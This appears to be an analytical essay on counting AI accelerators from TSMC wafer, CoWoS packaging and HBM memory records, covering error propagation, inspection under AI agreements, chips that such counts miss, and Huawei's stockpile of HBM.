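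The two differ mainly in the supply they use for comparison. The shorter analysis assumes that TSMC prints an accelerator's dies about 16 weeks before the sale, so it compares 2025 sales with wafers made between September 2024 and August 2025. Because TSMC was expanding, the supply in that period was only 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. The methodology uses calendar 2025, when the supply was about 3.83 million. As a result, 383,000 wafers would be 10 percent of the methodology's supply but 11 or 12 percent of the shorter analysis's supply.

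The same applies to CoWoS. The four designers' 561,000 packaging wafers are 87 percent of the supply in the methodology and 90 to 97 percent of the supply in the shorter analysis. For HBM, the difference in supply alone would change the designers' share by more than the two reported shares differ. In the methodology, the four designers used $31.5 billion of memory, which would be almost all of the $31.6 billion supply in the shorter analysis. The two figures for the designers' memory use must therefore also differ. One likely reason is that the shorter analysis adds only the growth in Nvidia's inventory over the year, while the methodology adds most of the year-end balance.

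TSMC's accounts suggest that the logic share could be higher than either figure. In its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC said that AI accelerators brought in a "high-teens" percentage of its 2025 revenue of $122 billion. If that means 17 to 19 percent, it is $21 billion to $23 billion. Epoch AI's estimate for the four designers is only $15.3 billion, with $7.0 billion for logic wafers and $8.3 billion for CoWoS. The difference could come from designers that Epoch AI doesn't track, services such as testing, or higher prices than Epoch AI assumes.

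Advanced packaging and testing brought in slightly over 10 percent of TSMC's revenue, or about $12 billion. If accelerators accounted for all of that, their wafers would still have brought in about $8.5 billion. If they accounted for only $8.3 billion, their wafers could have brought in as much as $15 billion. Assuming those were all 3- and 5-nanometer wafers, accelerators' share of TSMC's revenue from such wafers was between 13 and 23 percent. Epoch AI's figure of $7.0 billion would be 11 percent.

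### How a small error grows

Suppose an analyst knows exactly how much of each input went into other products, but the estimate of total supply is off by 5 percent. The whole error ends up in the amount left for accelerators:

error in accelerators' use = error in total supply ÷ accelerators' share of supply

The table applies this formula to Epoch AI's 2025 figures.

| Input | Total supply | Used for accelerators | 5 percent of supply | Error in accelerators' use |
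|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | 3.83 million | 383,000 | 191,000 | 50% |
| CoWoS wafers | 645,000 | 561,000 | 32,000 | 5.7% |
| HBM | $35.1 billion | $31.5 billion | $1.8 billion | 5.6% |

A 5-nanometer wafer costs about $17,500 and a B200 contains about $900 of logic, so one wafer provides enough logic for roughly 19 B200s. An error of 191,000 logic wafers therefore equals about 3.7 million B200s. The same percentage error is about 516,000 B200s for CoWoS and 605,000 for HBM.

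If accelerators accounted for 20 percent of logic wafers, which would be consistent with TSMC's revenue, the error would fall from 50 to 25 percent, still more than four times the error from CoWoS records.

Public estimates of supply are probably not accurate to within 5 percent. Epoch AI calculates its wafer totals by dividing TSMC's revenue by an assumed price. It assumes $20,000 for a 3-nanometer wafer, with a range of $17,000 to $22,000, so the count could be 9 percent lower or 18 percent higher. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC shipped about 1.19 million of these wafers in 2025. Epoch AI's figure is 8 percent higher for the year and 13 percent higher for the first quarter.

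CoWoS totals are no more certain than wafer totals. The range for CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025 is 7 percent either side of its midpoint, before any allowance for idle lines. But if both totals were off by 8 percent, the estimate of accelerators' use would be off by 80 percent with logic wafers and only 9 percent with CoWoS. The logic wafer total would have to be accurate to within 0.6 percent to give as good an estimate as a CoWoS total that is off by 5 percent.

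### When other uses are uncertain too

Nobody outside these companies knows the other uses exactly. For logic wafers, the analyst would have to estimate production of many other chips. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) lists Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel among TSMC's 3-nanometer customers, and each has several products with dies of different sizes.

The next table keeps the 5 percent error in total supply and adds an error in the estimate of other uses. It shows the worst case, in which one estimate is too high and the other too low.

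| Error in other uses | Logic wafers | CoWoS wafers | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| 5 percent | 95% | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| 10 percent | 140% | 7.2% | 6.7% |

With an error above 100 percent, the analyst couldn't rule out a count of zero accelerators. The CoWoS and HBM figures hardly change, because there is little else to subtract.

Errors can also cancel. If the analyst estimates both the total and the other uses from the same mistaken wafer price, and both come out 5 percent too high, their difference is also only 5 percent too high. The 50 percent error applies when the two estimates come from separate evidence, such as TSMC's revenue for the total and phone sales for the other uses.

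After subtraction, the analyst still has to convert wafers into accelerators. Packaging records are better for this too, because packaging yields vary less. If 60 dies of Blackwell's size fit on a logic wafer and 50 to 85 percent of them work, 1,000 logic wafers supply enough dies for 15,000 to 25,500 B200s. At 16 packages each, 1,000 packaging wafers make 11,800 to 15,700 B200s, even if yields range from 74 percent, the lowest estimate for early Blackwell, to 98 percent. Both conversions depend on the product mix. A Blackwell package has twice as many logic dies as a Hopper package but takes up only 1.75 times as much of a packaging wafer, so a mistake about the mix distorts a logic count slightly more.

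### The gap is narrowing

The 10 percent share is for 2025 and combines 5-nanometer and 3-nanometer wafers. Most of Nvidia's accelerators that year used the older 5-nanometer generation. Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's newest Trainium and Google's newest TPUs use 3-nanometer wafers. Chiam and colleagues forecast in March that AI-related chips would take just under 60 percent of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers in 2026 and 86 percent in 2027.

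Those percentages include the ordinary processors and network chips in AI servers, which an analyst would have to subtract. If accelerators made up three-quarters of the AI-related wafers (an invented figure), their share of 3-nanometer supply would be about 45 percent in 2026 and 65 percent in 2027. A 5 percent error in the total would then cause an error in the accelerator estimate of 11 percent in 2026 and 8 percent in 2027.

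CoWoS may become less exclusive to accelerators. In *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC chairman C.C. Wei said that AI agents were reviving demand for ordinary processors in AI data centers. Yang reported that Morgan Stanley expects these processors to increase AMD's use of CoWoS in 2027. If accelerators' share of CoWoS fell to 75 percent, the error would rise to 6.7 percent, and packaging records would have only a small advantage over 3-nanometer wafer records.

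This helps an analyst only if they look at the right wafers. Blackwell was still expected to outsell Rubin in 2026, so a 3-nanometer count for the year would miss most of Nvidia's accelerators. TSMC still got 28 percent of its wafer revenue from 5-nanometer production in the third quarter, compared with 33 percent from 3-nanometer, according to Zheng (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*. Accelerators will later move to 2-nanometer wafers and again share production lines with phone processors.

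### An inspector who can read the product names

The errors above affect people who see only totals. TSMC presumably records wafers by chip design, so it can count its B200 wafers without subtracting phone processors. It has to run each design as a separate job because each needs its own masks, the patterned plates that a lithography machine uses to print the circuits.

Suppose those records show 200,000 wafers of B200 dies, and tests found 7.6 million good dies on them. That is enough for 3.8 million accelerators before packaging losses, regardless of how many phone processors TSMC made in the same building. A 1 percent error in the inspector's count of good dies causes a 1 percent error in the result. An inspector with product-level records therefore gains almost none of the advantage that packaging and memory records give outsiders in the subtraction.

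Several proposals for AI agreements would give inspectors this kind of access. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests inspecting chip factories to determine the number and type of chips they make, partly from the factories' records. Scher and Thiergart add inventory audits and a documented chain of custody, in which each firm records the components it stores and passes on. In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals and found that six included some form of production tracking but only three included inspections of chip factories.

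A factory could still deliberately mislabel wafers or leave some out of its records. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests looking for unreported production by checking a factory's purchases of materials and monitoring what leaves the site. But a check on purchases relies on totals, so accelerators' share matters again.

Making the dies for 100,000 hidden B200s takes about 5,200 logic wafers, or 0.13 percent of the 2025 supply. Packaging them takes 6,400 CoWoS wafers, or 1 percent of CoWoS supply, and their memory is about 0.8 percent of the HBM market. An audit of packaging materials could therefore be about seven times less precise than an audit of logic wafers and still have the same chance of detecting the hidden accelerators. But 1 percent is still small enough to pass for scrap, so the inspector would want to check individual plants and customers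 as well as the world total.

### Dies that nobody has packaged

Unlike packaging and memory records, wafer records include dies that are waiting to be packaged. Leaving these dies out is correct when counting the accelerators a country can use today, but they may be the most important part of an estimate of how many it could have next year. Huawei's die bank is the best-known example of such a stockpile. A country could make dies for years, join an agreement that stops wafer production, and then package the dies.

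An inspector can estimate such a stockpile only by combining both kinds of record:

unpackaged dies = good dies made − dies used in packaging − dies sold or scrapped

This subtraction can magnify errors in the same way. If a company made 2 million good dies and used 1.8 million, it has 200,000 left. An inspector who overestimated production by 5 percent would put the stockpile at 300,000. Counting the dies in storage would be more reliable if the company let the inspector see all of them.

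### How early each record gives warning

Wafer records come earlier, but how much earlier depends on which wafer record an inspector uses. Epoch AI's methodology uses lags of 10 weeks for logic and 8 for packaging, so a record of *finished* wafers gives only two more weeks' notice than a record of packaging starts. Epoch AI is unsure of the logic lag, which it puts at 12 weeks in its FAQ and 16 in its shorter analysis. A record of wafers *entering* production would come much earlier, since printing an advanced wafer takes months.

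Memory records can also give early notice, because the packaging plant needs the stacks before it can start. Epoch AI's range for HBM is 8 to 16 weeks before the sale. But a large memory order could mean that a company will soon build more accelerators or that it fears a shortage.

The earliest evidence is in a chip factory's planning records. TSMC says customers now work with it at least two to three years before production. In September Chen reported that Amazon had increased its AI chip tape-outs, in which a designer hands a finished design to the factory. Tape-outs show which new accelerators are coming, but not how many the customer will order. Packaging plants must also prepare for new products, but the designer has to settle the logic die before anyone can make it.

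### Numbers and computing power

An agreement might limit computing power instead of the number of accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten note that its threshold could be a total amount of computation or a processing speed. Simple counts would then be less useful, because two accelerators can need very different amounts of logic, packaging and memory, as Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* points out.

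Logic wafer records can show changes in computing power more accurately than packaging or memory records. A B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100 at the same kind of calculation. If a company replaces every H100 with a B200, the number of logic dies doubles, while the number of memory stacks rises by only 60 percent and the number of packages stays the same.

The relationship is weaker across chips from different designers. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers meant for phones in 2026 could instead make about 700,000 Rubins or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7s. A wafer total doesn't show which of these a factory made, or how fast they are. Weakened products such as the H20 cause a different problem. Nvidia limited the H20's speed without shrinking its die to match, so counts of wafers, packages and memory would all make H20s look more powerful than they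 are.

An inspector who has product names can avoid these approximations by multiplying the number of each model by its tested speed. Packaging records suit this method because they are already close to a count of finished units. Wafer records must also be converted from dies to packages, and the answer can change if the same die goes into packages of different sizes.

### Which record should each user choose?

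The best official data available to a public researcher covers wafers, the least useful total for counting accelerators. TSMC publishes its revenue for each generation of wafers every quarter, usually about two weeks after the quarter ends. For packaging, it gave only a rough share of annual revenue, which included testing, and outside estimates of CoWoS capacity rely heavily on unnamed suppliers. CoWoS and HBM totals are still better for estimating the number of accelerators, because a moderate error in them distorts the estimate much less than a similar error in the wafer total would. Wafer totals are useful for ruling out extreme claims. For example, making 20 million B200s in a year would take about a million logic wafers, more than a quarter of the 2025 supply. For Nvidia alone, the company's revenue and shipment statements are more direct evidence than any of these totals.

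*A government with trade data* will probably learn most from HBM. HBM shipped from South Korea to a packaging plant in Taiwan crosses a border, so customs officials record it. A logic wafer that TSMC prints and packages in Taiwan crosses no border, and neither does the packaging wafer. Customs records usually give a value and a product category, so the government would still need to know prices and separate HBM from other memory. It would also miss any memory made and packaged in the same country. If it can require companies to report shipments by product and customer, it has much the same information as an inspector and does not need to rely on subtraction.

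*An inspector inside the factories* should start with the packaging plant's count of good packages for each model, since that is closest to the number of usable accelerators. Wafer and die-test records would then show how many more could be made from dies in storage. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests monitoring HBM production, logic die fabrication and the later steps together. If the inspector could visit only one kind of plant, the packaging plant would be the better choice under a limit on finished accelerators. Under a ban on making new ones, the wafer factory would be better, because an inspector there could discover a violation before there were any dies to hide.

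## Which accelerators would such a count miss?

CoWoS records leave out accelerators that use another packaging process, and HBM records leave out those that use another kind of memory. These gaps were small in 2025, but they are growing because TSMC can't package as many chips as its customers want, and because some newer designs don't use HBM.

If Intel packages an accelerator with HBM, TSMC's packaging records won't include it, but the memory makers' records still will. An accelerator with neither CoWoS nor HBM is missing from both sets of records, so an inspector would need another way to count it.

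### Intel's alternative to CoWoS

The main rival to CoWoS is Intel's EMIB, short for embedded multi-die interconnect bridge. Intel sets small pieces of densely wired silicon into the substrate only where two dies meet, instead of putting one interposer under all the dies. Connections between neighboring dies run through these bridges, and the rest go straight into the substrate. Unlike the bridges in CoWoS-L, these are not part of an interposer, so a count of interposer wafers would miss accelerators packaged with EMIB.

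Small bridges also waste less silicon at the edge of a wafer than large interposers. Tom's Hardware's *Google reportedly books Intel for packaging more than 3 million TPUs* cites a Bernstein estimate that CoWoS for a processor like Rubin costs $900 to $1,000, while EMIB costs a few hundred dollars. Bernstein cautioned that Intel had no record of producing such packages for outside customers.

In the original EMIB, power had to travel around each bridge through the substrate, which is a poor route for accelerators that draw as much current as those with HBM4. A newer version, EMIB-T, has vertical wires through the bridges that carry power straight up to the dies.

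Intel has used EMIB in its own products for years. One of them, Ponte Vecchio, was a data-center accelerator with HBM, and the US supercomputer Aurora contains 63,744 of them. None would appear in CoWoS records, but TSMC made their main computing dies, so those dies would appear in TSMC's wafer records.

No outside customer seems to have an AI accelerator in volume production with EMIB yet. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that none of the named customers did. According to *인텔 "메모리 3사 HBM 검증 완료"…2027년 'EMIB-T' 본격 양산* (권, 2026), Intel said at a briefing in early December that the first EMIB-T customer, which it didn't name, had finished its design. Intel also said that it had started making the first batches and that volume would rise in 2027.

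Other companies are at earlier stages:

- *Microsoft* announced in November that its own Azure chips would use EMIB. It was the first company to commit to the technology publicly, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer*.
- *Google* has reportedly ordered more than 3 million TPUs for 2028. The figure comes from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information, a technology publication. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction* separately reports SemiAnalysis's view that Google's next TPU will use EMIB-T.
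- *Amazon's* cloud division and *Cisco* are also customers of Intel's contract manufacturing business, 권 reports, but this doesn't show that either has an accelerator in production there.
- *Nvidia* is evaluating Intel's packaging for a processor due in 2028, and TrendForce reported that *Meta* was considering EMIB for its MTIA accelerators.

HBM compatibility no longer seems to be a technical obstacle for EMIB. In June, SK hynix was still testing whether its HBM worked reliably with EMIB, but in December Intel said it had validated HBM from three makers, presumably SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. Intel's yields are less clear. *英特尔称已完成三大HBM厂商认证，9倍光罩封装启动生产* (李, 2026) noted that Intel said they were above its year-end target but gave no figure. In May, TrendForce's *Intel's EMIB Reportedly Gains Traction at Google, Meta* (2026) relayed a report that yields for EMIB in general were about 90 percent.

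The Google order alone could leave a noticeable gap in CoWoS records. Suppose TSMC's capacity averages 240,000 packaging wafers a month in 2028, which is between the projections for the end of 2027 and for 2028. At 9 to 16 packages per wafer, TSMC could make 26 million to 46 million packages that year. If Intel made another 3 million, a count limited to CoWoS would miss 6 to 10 percent of the combined total.

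An inspector could count bridges instead of packaging wafers:

accelerators = bridges used × packaging yield ÷ bridges per accelerator

The number of bridges varies by model, just as the number of memory stacks does. Intel says a package 80 millimeters square has 12 bridges and one 120 millimeters square has 20. A million bridges would be enough for about 83,000 of the smaller packages or 50,000 of the larger ones. Substrates would be easier to count, since each package has one.

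### Other packaging companies

Such a count may already miss more accelerators from independent packaging companies than from Intel. If the midpoints of TrendForce's June estimates for the end of 2026 are right, an inspector who visited only TSMC would miss about 30 percent of packaging capacity.

These companies include Amkor and the Taiwanese firm ASE, which owns another large packager, SPIL. ASE and SPIL attach finished CoWoS modules to substrates for TSMC and also sell their own dense packaging. AsiaAI.FYI reports that the CoWoS shortage is sending extra work to Amkor and UMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that can supply interposers.

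Splitting the packaging work between companies can cause double counting. If TSMC joins the dies to the interposer and SPIL attaches the module to a substrate, the same accelerator appears in both companies' records. An inspector could avoid this by counting each accelerator only at the plant that attached its memory.

Comparing wafer, memory, packaging and substrate records protects much less against falsification if one corporate group keeps them all, as Samsung could. Samsung can make the logic dies and the HBM and package them together, and the South Korean startup Rebellions uses it for all three in its Rebel-Quad accelerator. An affiliate, Samsung Electro-Mechanics, makes substrates.

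Some packagers are also developing rectangular panels to replace round wafers. A panel 310 millimeters square would hold 25 Blackwell-sized interposers in five rows of five, compared with 16 on a wafer. An inspector who mistook 1,000 panels for 1,000 wafers would count 16,000 packages instead of 25,000, missing 36 percent of them.

### Processors that keep their memory on the chip

A few accelerator designs use SRAM, which is memory on the logic die itself, as their main memory, so they need neither HBM nor an interposer to connect it. SRAM is much faster than HBM but takes up far more silicon per gigabyte. Most accelerators have a little SRAM and many gigabytes of HBM.

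The American company Cerebras takes this furthest by making one processor from a whole wafer. TSMC prints 84 identical sections on the wafer and wires them together across the gaps where a saw would normally cut (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026, *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*). The current design, the WSE-3, has about 29 times as much silicon as a B200 but only 44 gigabytes of SRAM, slightly more than one 36-gigabyte HBM stack holds. Cerebras assembles the systems itself.

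Cerebras sells these systems for both training and inference (running a finished model), and says in its stock-market prospectus that it has a record of large-scale training (Cerebras, 2026). But each wafer exchanges data with the outside at only 150 gigabytes a second, a sixth of the rate between a Blackwell GPU and its neighbors, which makes it harder to spread a large model across many wafers. OpenAI uses Cerebras for fast inference, including, since September, for a full-size model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system*.

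Cerebras's revenue puts a rough upper limit on the number of systems it sold in 2025. The company took in $510 million that year, and Xie and colleagues estimate that a system cost $350,000 to build before memory prices rose. If all of that revenue had come from systems sold at cost, Cerebras would have sold about 1,460. Actual sales were probably well below that.

This limit doesn't include systems that Cerebras keeps and rents out, which are a growing part of its business. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026) reports that hardware revenue fell from $97 million to $69 million in a year, while revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled to $142 million. An analyst who followed only hardware sales would think production was shrinking.

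Contracted power gives a better idea of future volume. OpenAI has agreed to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras computing capacity from 2026 to 2028. Each WSE-3 wafer uses 25 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts could run 30,000 of them. The newer CS-4 runs its wafers faster and uses an estimated 120 to 140 kilowatts for three wafers, which would reduce the number to between 16,000 and 19,000. Power for cooling and other equipment would reduce both numbers.

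In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, one older wafer is about as fast as seven B200s, and one of the faster wafers is about as fast as eleven. With either wafer, the OpenAI deal would add roughly as much computing power as 200,000 B200s over three years. That is less than 5 percent of the number of accelerators Nvidia sold in 2025 alone. The contribution would be even smaller in the 4-bit arithmetic often used for inference, where one B300 nearly matches a WSE-3.

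Wafer records are the best way to count these processors. Cerebras designs in spare cores and TSMC changes the upper wiring of each batch to avoid defects, so nearly every wafer ends up in a working system. Each good wafer makes one accelerator, so there is no need to estimate dies per wafer. An inspector could check the count against the number of power modules supplied by the American company Vicor, since each wafer needs 84.

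### Nvidia's Groq chips

Nvidia now sells an accelerator without HBM too. In December 2025, the company paid about $20 billion to license technology and hire staff from Groq, a startup whose chips also rely on SRAM. The first resulting chip, the Groq 3, has 500 megabytes of memory, and Samsung makes it on a 4-nanometer process (SamMobile, 2026). In August, Shaik (2026) reported in *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip* that full-scale production had begun.

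The Groq 3 is for inference, not training. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* explains that Nvidia wants to divide inference between different chips. A GPU can process the prompt, which takes a lot of calculation, and the Groq chip can help generate the answer, which depends more on memory speed. The Groq 3 reads its memory almost seven times as fast as Rubin does. Many buyers will presumably use the two together, so a count of CoWoS packages would still include the GPUs in those systems.

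Adding a million Groq chips to a million Rubins and reporting 2 million accelerators would greatly exaggerate the computing power. It would take 576 Groq chips to match the memory of one Rubin, and Xie and colleagues equate about 50 Groq chips with 16 GPUs by system cost, or roughly three to one.

A count based on TSMC's wafer and packaging records would miss the Groq 3, so an inspector would need Samsung's wafer records. An inspector could also count the chips at server assembly. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's 35x AI Inferencing Leap Arrives Early* relays a report that Foxconn is the only supplier of the trays that hold them. The reports describe an earlier and larger rollout than expected, but they don't establish how many chips Nvidia has shipped.

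### Cheaper memory and gaming cards

Other chips use GDDR, the memory on most graphics cards, or LPDDR, the memory in phones. Both are slower than HBM but cheaper, and connect through ordinary wiring without an interposer. Qualcomm's AI200, for example, uses LPDDR for inference. A count based on HBM records would probably also miss Huawei's Ascend 950PR.

In 2025 Nvidia announced Rubin CPX, a GDDR-based chip for processing long prompts, but it may not have reached customers. 3DTested's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal produces its first chip* (2026) reports that the Groq 3 displaced one of Nvidia's own designs from the company's plans. That design may have been Rubin CPX.

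Gaming and workstation cards are the hardest to classify. Companies sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year. The same card can run games at home or an AI model in an office, and production records can't show how it is used. Some of these products are accelerators even under a narrow definition. For example, Nvidia sells a server version of its RTX Pro 6000 workstation card, which has 96 gigabytes of GDDR memory.

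Gaming cards are much less suitable for training large models. A top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory and exchanges data with other cards at about 64 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for a Blackwell accelerator. A developer could use such cards to train small models or adapt existing models, but training a leading model would mean linking a huge number of them through slow connections.

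Counting GDDR chips wouldn't help much, because most of them go into gaming cards. An inspector would do better to look for large orders of servers and networking equipment.

### Other products that use the same packaging

A count can also be too high because other products use CoWoS. *Programmable chips*, which users can reconfigure after manufacture, were among the first CoWoS products, and some have HBM. Some *network chips*, which direct traffic between computers, also have HBM. A customer's name may not distinguish these products from accelerators, since Broadcom handles Google's TPUs and also sells network chips, and AMD sells both accelerators and programmable chips.

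Morgan Stanley expected server processors to raise AMD's CoWoS use in 2027, according to the August 2026 forecast that Yang reported. If they do, they could become the largest of these other uses. TSMC could package about 2.14 million wafers in 2027 if its monthly capacity grows steadily from 130,000 wafers at the end of 2026 to 227,000 at the end of 2027. If server processors took 5 percent of those wafers (an invented figure), an analyst who assumed those 107,000 wafers held Blackwell-sized accelerators would count 1.7 million too many.

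Memory records can correct this error, because most server processors don't use HBM. For example, 1,000 wafers of Blackwell packages need 128,000 HBM stacks. If the plant attached only 115,200, about 10 percent of the wafers may have gone into products without HBM. The calculation works less well for programmable and network chips that have one or two stacks.

"Advanced packaging" also covers more than CoWoS. Chen reported in September that Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's advanced chipmaking and packaging capacity. Apple's phone processors use other TSMC packaging processes, so an analyst who converted an advanced packaging total into a number of accelerators would mistakenly count many phone processors.

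EMIB is even less exclusive to accelerators. Intel has shipped more than 150 million products that use its older EMIB or its die-stacking process, including many ordinary processors. An inspector could therefore learn little about accelerators from a count of all the bridges Intel made. If designers move from CoWoS to EMIB, an inspector will depend more on records that identify each product.

### Is coverage falling?

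A count based on CoWoS records is starting to miss a growing share of accelerators. Groq 3 is already in mass production, and chips that Intel packages for outside customers could add many more to the missed total from 2027. The CoWoS shortage gives those customers a strong reason to switch to Intel. *Intel's EMIB-T heads for fab rollout this year* (Tom's Hardware) cites a report that Google cut its 2026 TPU target by 1 million because it couldn't get enough CoWoS capacity.

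HBM records should miss fewer accelerators than packaging records, particularly among chips that can train large models, because EMIB accelerators will mostly need HBM too. SRAM is unlikely to replace HBM soon. Cerebras gained only 10 percent more SRAM when it moved from a 7- to a 5-nanometer process, and Xie and colleagues point out that SRAM cells have barely shrunk since. HBM records are more likely to miss inference chips, since a company can choose a chip for its inference speed and use others for training.

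An inspector should therefore start with HBM shipments and follow them to every packaging plant that receives them. If Google's 3 million TPUs have eight stacks each, as the TPU v7 does, Intel or its contractors will need 24 million stacks. Deliveries on that scale could reveal a packaging plant that the inspector didn't know about. For accelerators without HBM, the inspector would need wafer records from TSMC and Samsung. An agreement should also define the chips it covers by performance, since a definition based on CoWoS or HBM would reward companies for designing around it.

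The table shows the position in early December 2026.

| Chip family | CoWoS | HBM | Suitable for training large models | Known or estimated volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin | Yes | Yes | Yes, except some weakened models | 4.5 million sold in 2025 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 1.1 million in 2025 |
| Google TPUs planned for EMIB | No | Yes | Yes | More than 3 million reportedly ordered for 2028 |
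| Microsoft chips planned for EMIB | No | Unclear | Unclear | No confirmed volume production |
| Intel Ponte Vecchio | No | Yes | Yes | At least 63,744, in Aurora |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | No | No | Yes, with limits | At most about 1,460 systems sold in 2025; up to 30,000 wafers for OpenAI by 2028 |
| Nvidia Groq 3 | No | No | No | In mass production; number unclear |
| Inference chips with LPDDR or GDDR | Usually no | No | Usually no | Unclear |
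| Gaming and workstation cards | Usually no | Usually no | Poorly suited | Tens of millions a year; share used for AI unclear |

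## What did memory supply show about Huawei's output?

Huawei is the closest thing to a real test of counting accelerators without the producer's cooperation. Analysts can estimate Nvidia's output from its revenue, but they know too little about sales of Huawei's Ascend accelerators to do the same, so they have had to estimate output from the supply of parts, as an inspector would. For 2025, memory supply gave a plausible upper limit on Huawei's production. In 2026 Huawei began mass-producing an accelerator that probably has no HBM, and the method stopped working for about half of the company's output.

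### More dies than memory

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, in violation of US export controls, and that China had acquired 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best accelerator at the time, has two logic dies and eight stacks. Before packaging losses, the memory was therefore enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs and the TSMC dies for about 1.45 million.

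Those totals are close, but Huawei also had dies from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 of the older 910B, which has one die. Both models need four stacks per die, so the product mix doesn't affect the comparison between dies and memory.

| Source of dies | Dies | Stacks needed |
|---|---|---|
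| TSMC | 2.9 million | 11.6 million |
| SMIC, 2025 | 2.5 million | 10 million |
| **Total** | **5.4 million** | **21.6 million** |

Huawei had only 13 million stacks, enough memory for about 60 percent of these dies. Counting dies alone would have given an estimate of 2.7 million 910Cs, about 1.1 million more than Huawei could make with its supply of memory, the scarcest part.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei would produce 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They thought that with unlimited memory it could have made 1.175 million that year and more than 5 million in 2026. The 1.175 million figure is hard to reconcile with their forecast that SMIC's dies alone would be enough for almost 1.5 million. By either figure, though, Huawei had more dies than it used.

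Die supply was also harder to estimate than memory supply. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) summarizes a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which estimated that Huawei had acquired just over 2 million dies made by TSMC. The study also estimated that SMIC could make 20,000 7-nanometer wafers a month, with a yield of around 20 percent. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. A wafer holds roughly 75 dies of the 910C's size, so it would supply about 15 good dies at a 20 percent yield and about 38 at 50 percent. SMIC also makes phone processors on the same production lines.

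TSMC's records might not have helped much either. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a shell company, so an inspector sorting wafers by customer would have attributed them to another customer. A teardown later found TSMC dies and Korean memory in the 910C, which confirmed where the parts came from but not how many Huawei had.

### The official figure

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascends that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). That is a quarter of the estimate by Patel and colleagues, who called Kessler's number "significantly off the mark". They argued that SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a small percentage of its capacity.

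Memory supply can't settle this disagreement, because it only limits how many accelerators Huawei could have made. Huawei could have built 200,000 and stored most of the stacks. But if a fifth of packages failed, making 200,000 910Cs a year would use 2 million stacks, and 13 million would last more than six years. It would be strange to buy that much older-generation memory for such a small production line. Kessler's figure would be easier to explain if it covered only accelerators with SMIC dies and left out those with dies stockpiled from TSMC.

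Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Ascends uses the same figure of 13 million stacks, so it is probably not an independent check.

### The rush before the controls

Most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) arrived just before it became illegal to sell it to China. The Commerce Department announced controls on HBM exports to China on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Grunewald and Akula (2026) explain in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that the rules also covered some of the equipment for making HBM. The rules were meant to stop China from buying or producing more advanced memory than it could already make.

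Accounts differ on which memory the rules cover. Patel and colleagues say the rules cover anything more advanced than HBM2E, which is a generation older than the memory in Nvidia's H100. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, say the rules also cover memory equivalent to HBM2E. Chinese companies rushed to buy HBM2E in December, which suggests they expected to lose access to it.

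According to Grunewald and Akula, the US government had been signaling for nine months that export controls were coming. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western accelerator designers, shipped 11.4 million stacks directly to China. About 7 million of those went in the month between the announcement and the deadline. Some foreign HBM has continued to reach China despite the controls.

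The December 2024 shipments alone were enough for 875,000 910Cs before losses. An analyst who converted monthly memory sales into accelerators would have counted all of them as that month's production, although Huawei was still using the stockpile in 2026. When a producer stockpiles on this scale, even annual memory sales are a poor guide to its output.

### Could market data have revealed the stockpile?

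Epoch AI thinks its estimates of the HBM market show the purchases. In the last quarter of 2024, the four big American designers left $2.65 billion of HBM unaccounted for, or 36 percent of the world's supply. Samsung's December shipments of seven million 16-gigabyte stacks would have cost $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion at $12 to $15 a gigabyte, so they could explain 51 to 63 percent of that amount. In the next quarter, after the controls took effect, the unaccounted-for amount fell to $940 million, or 15 percent of supply.

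The match is weaker than it first appears because much of the HBM supply was already unexplained before December. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 64 to 68 percent of HBM throughout 2024, which leaves 32 to 36 percent unexplained. The unexplained amount was larger in dollars in the last quarter mainly because the whole market grew by about half. If the unexplained share was 34 percent in the third quarter, it was worth $1.7 billion and then rose by only about $1 billion, less than the value of the December shipments alone.

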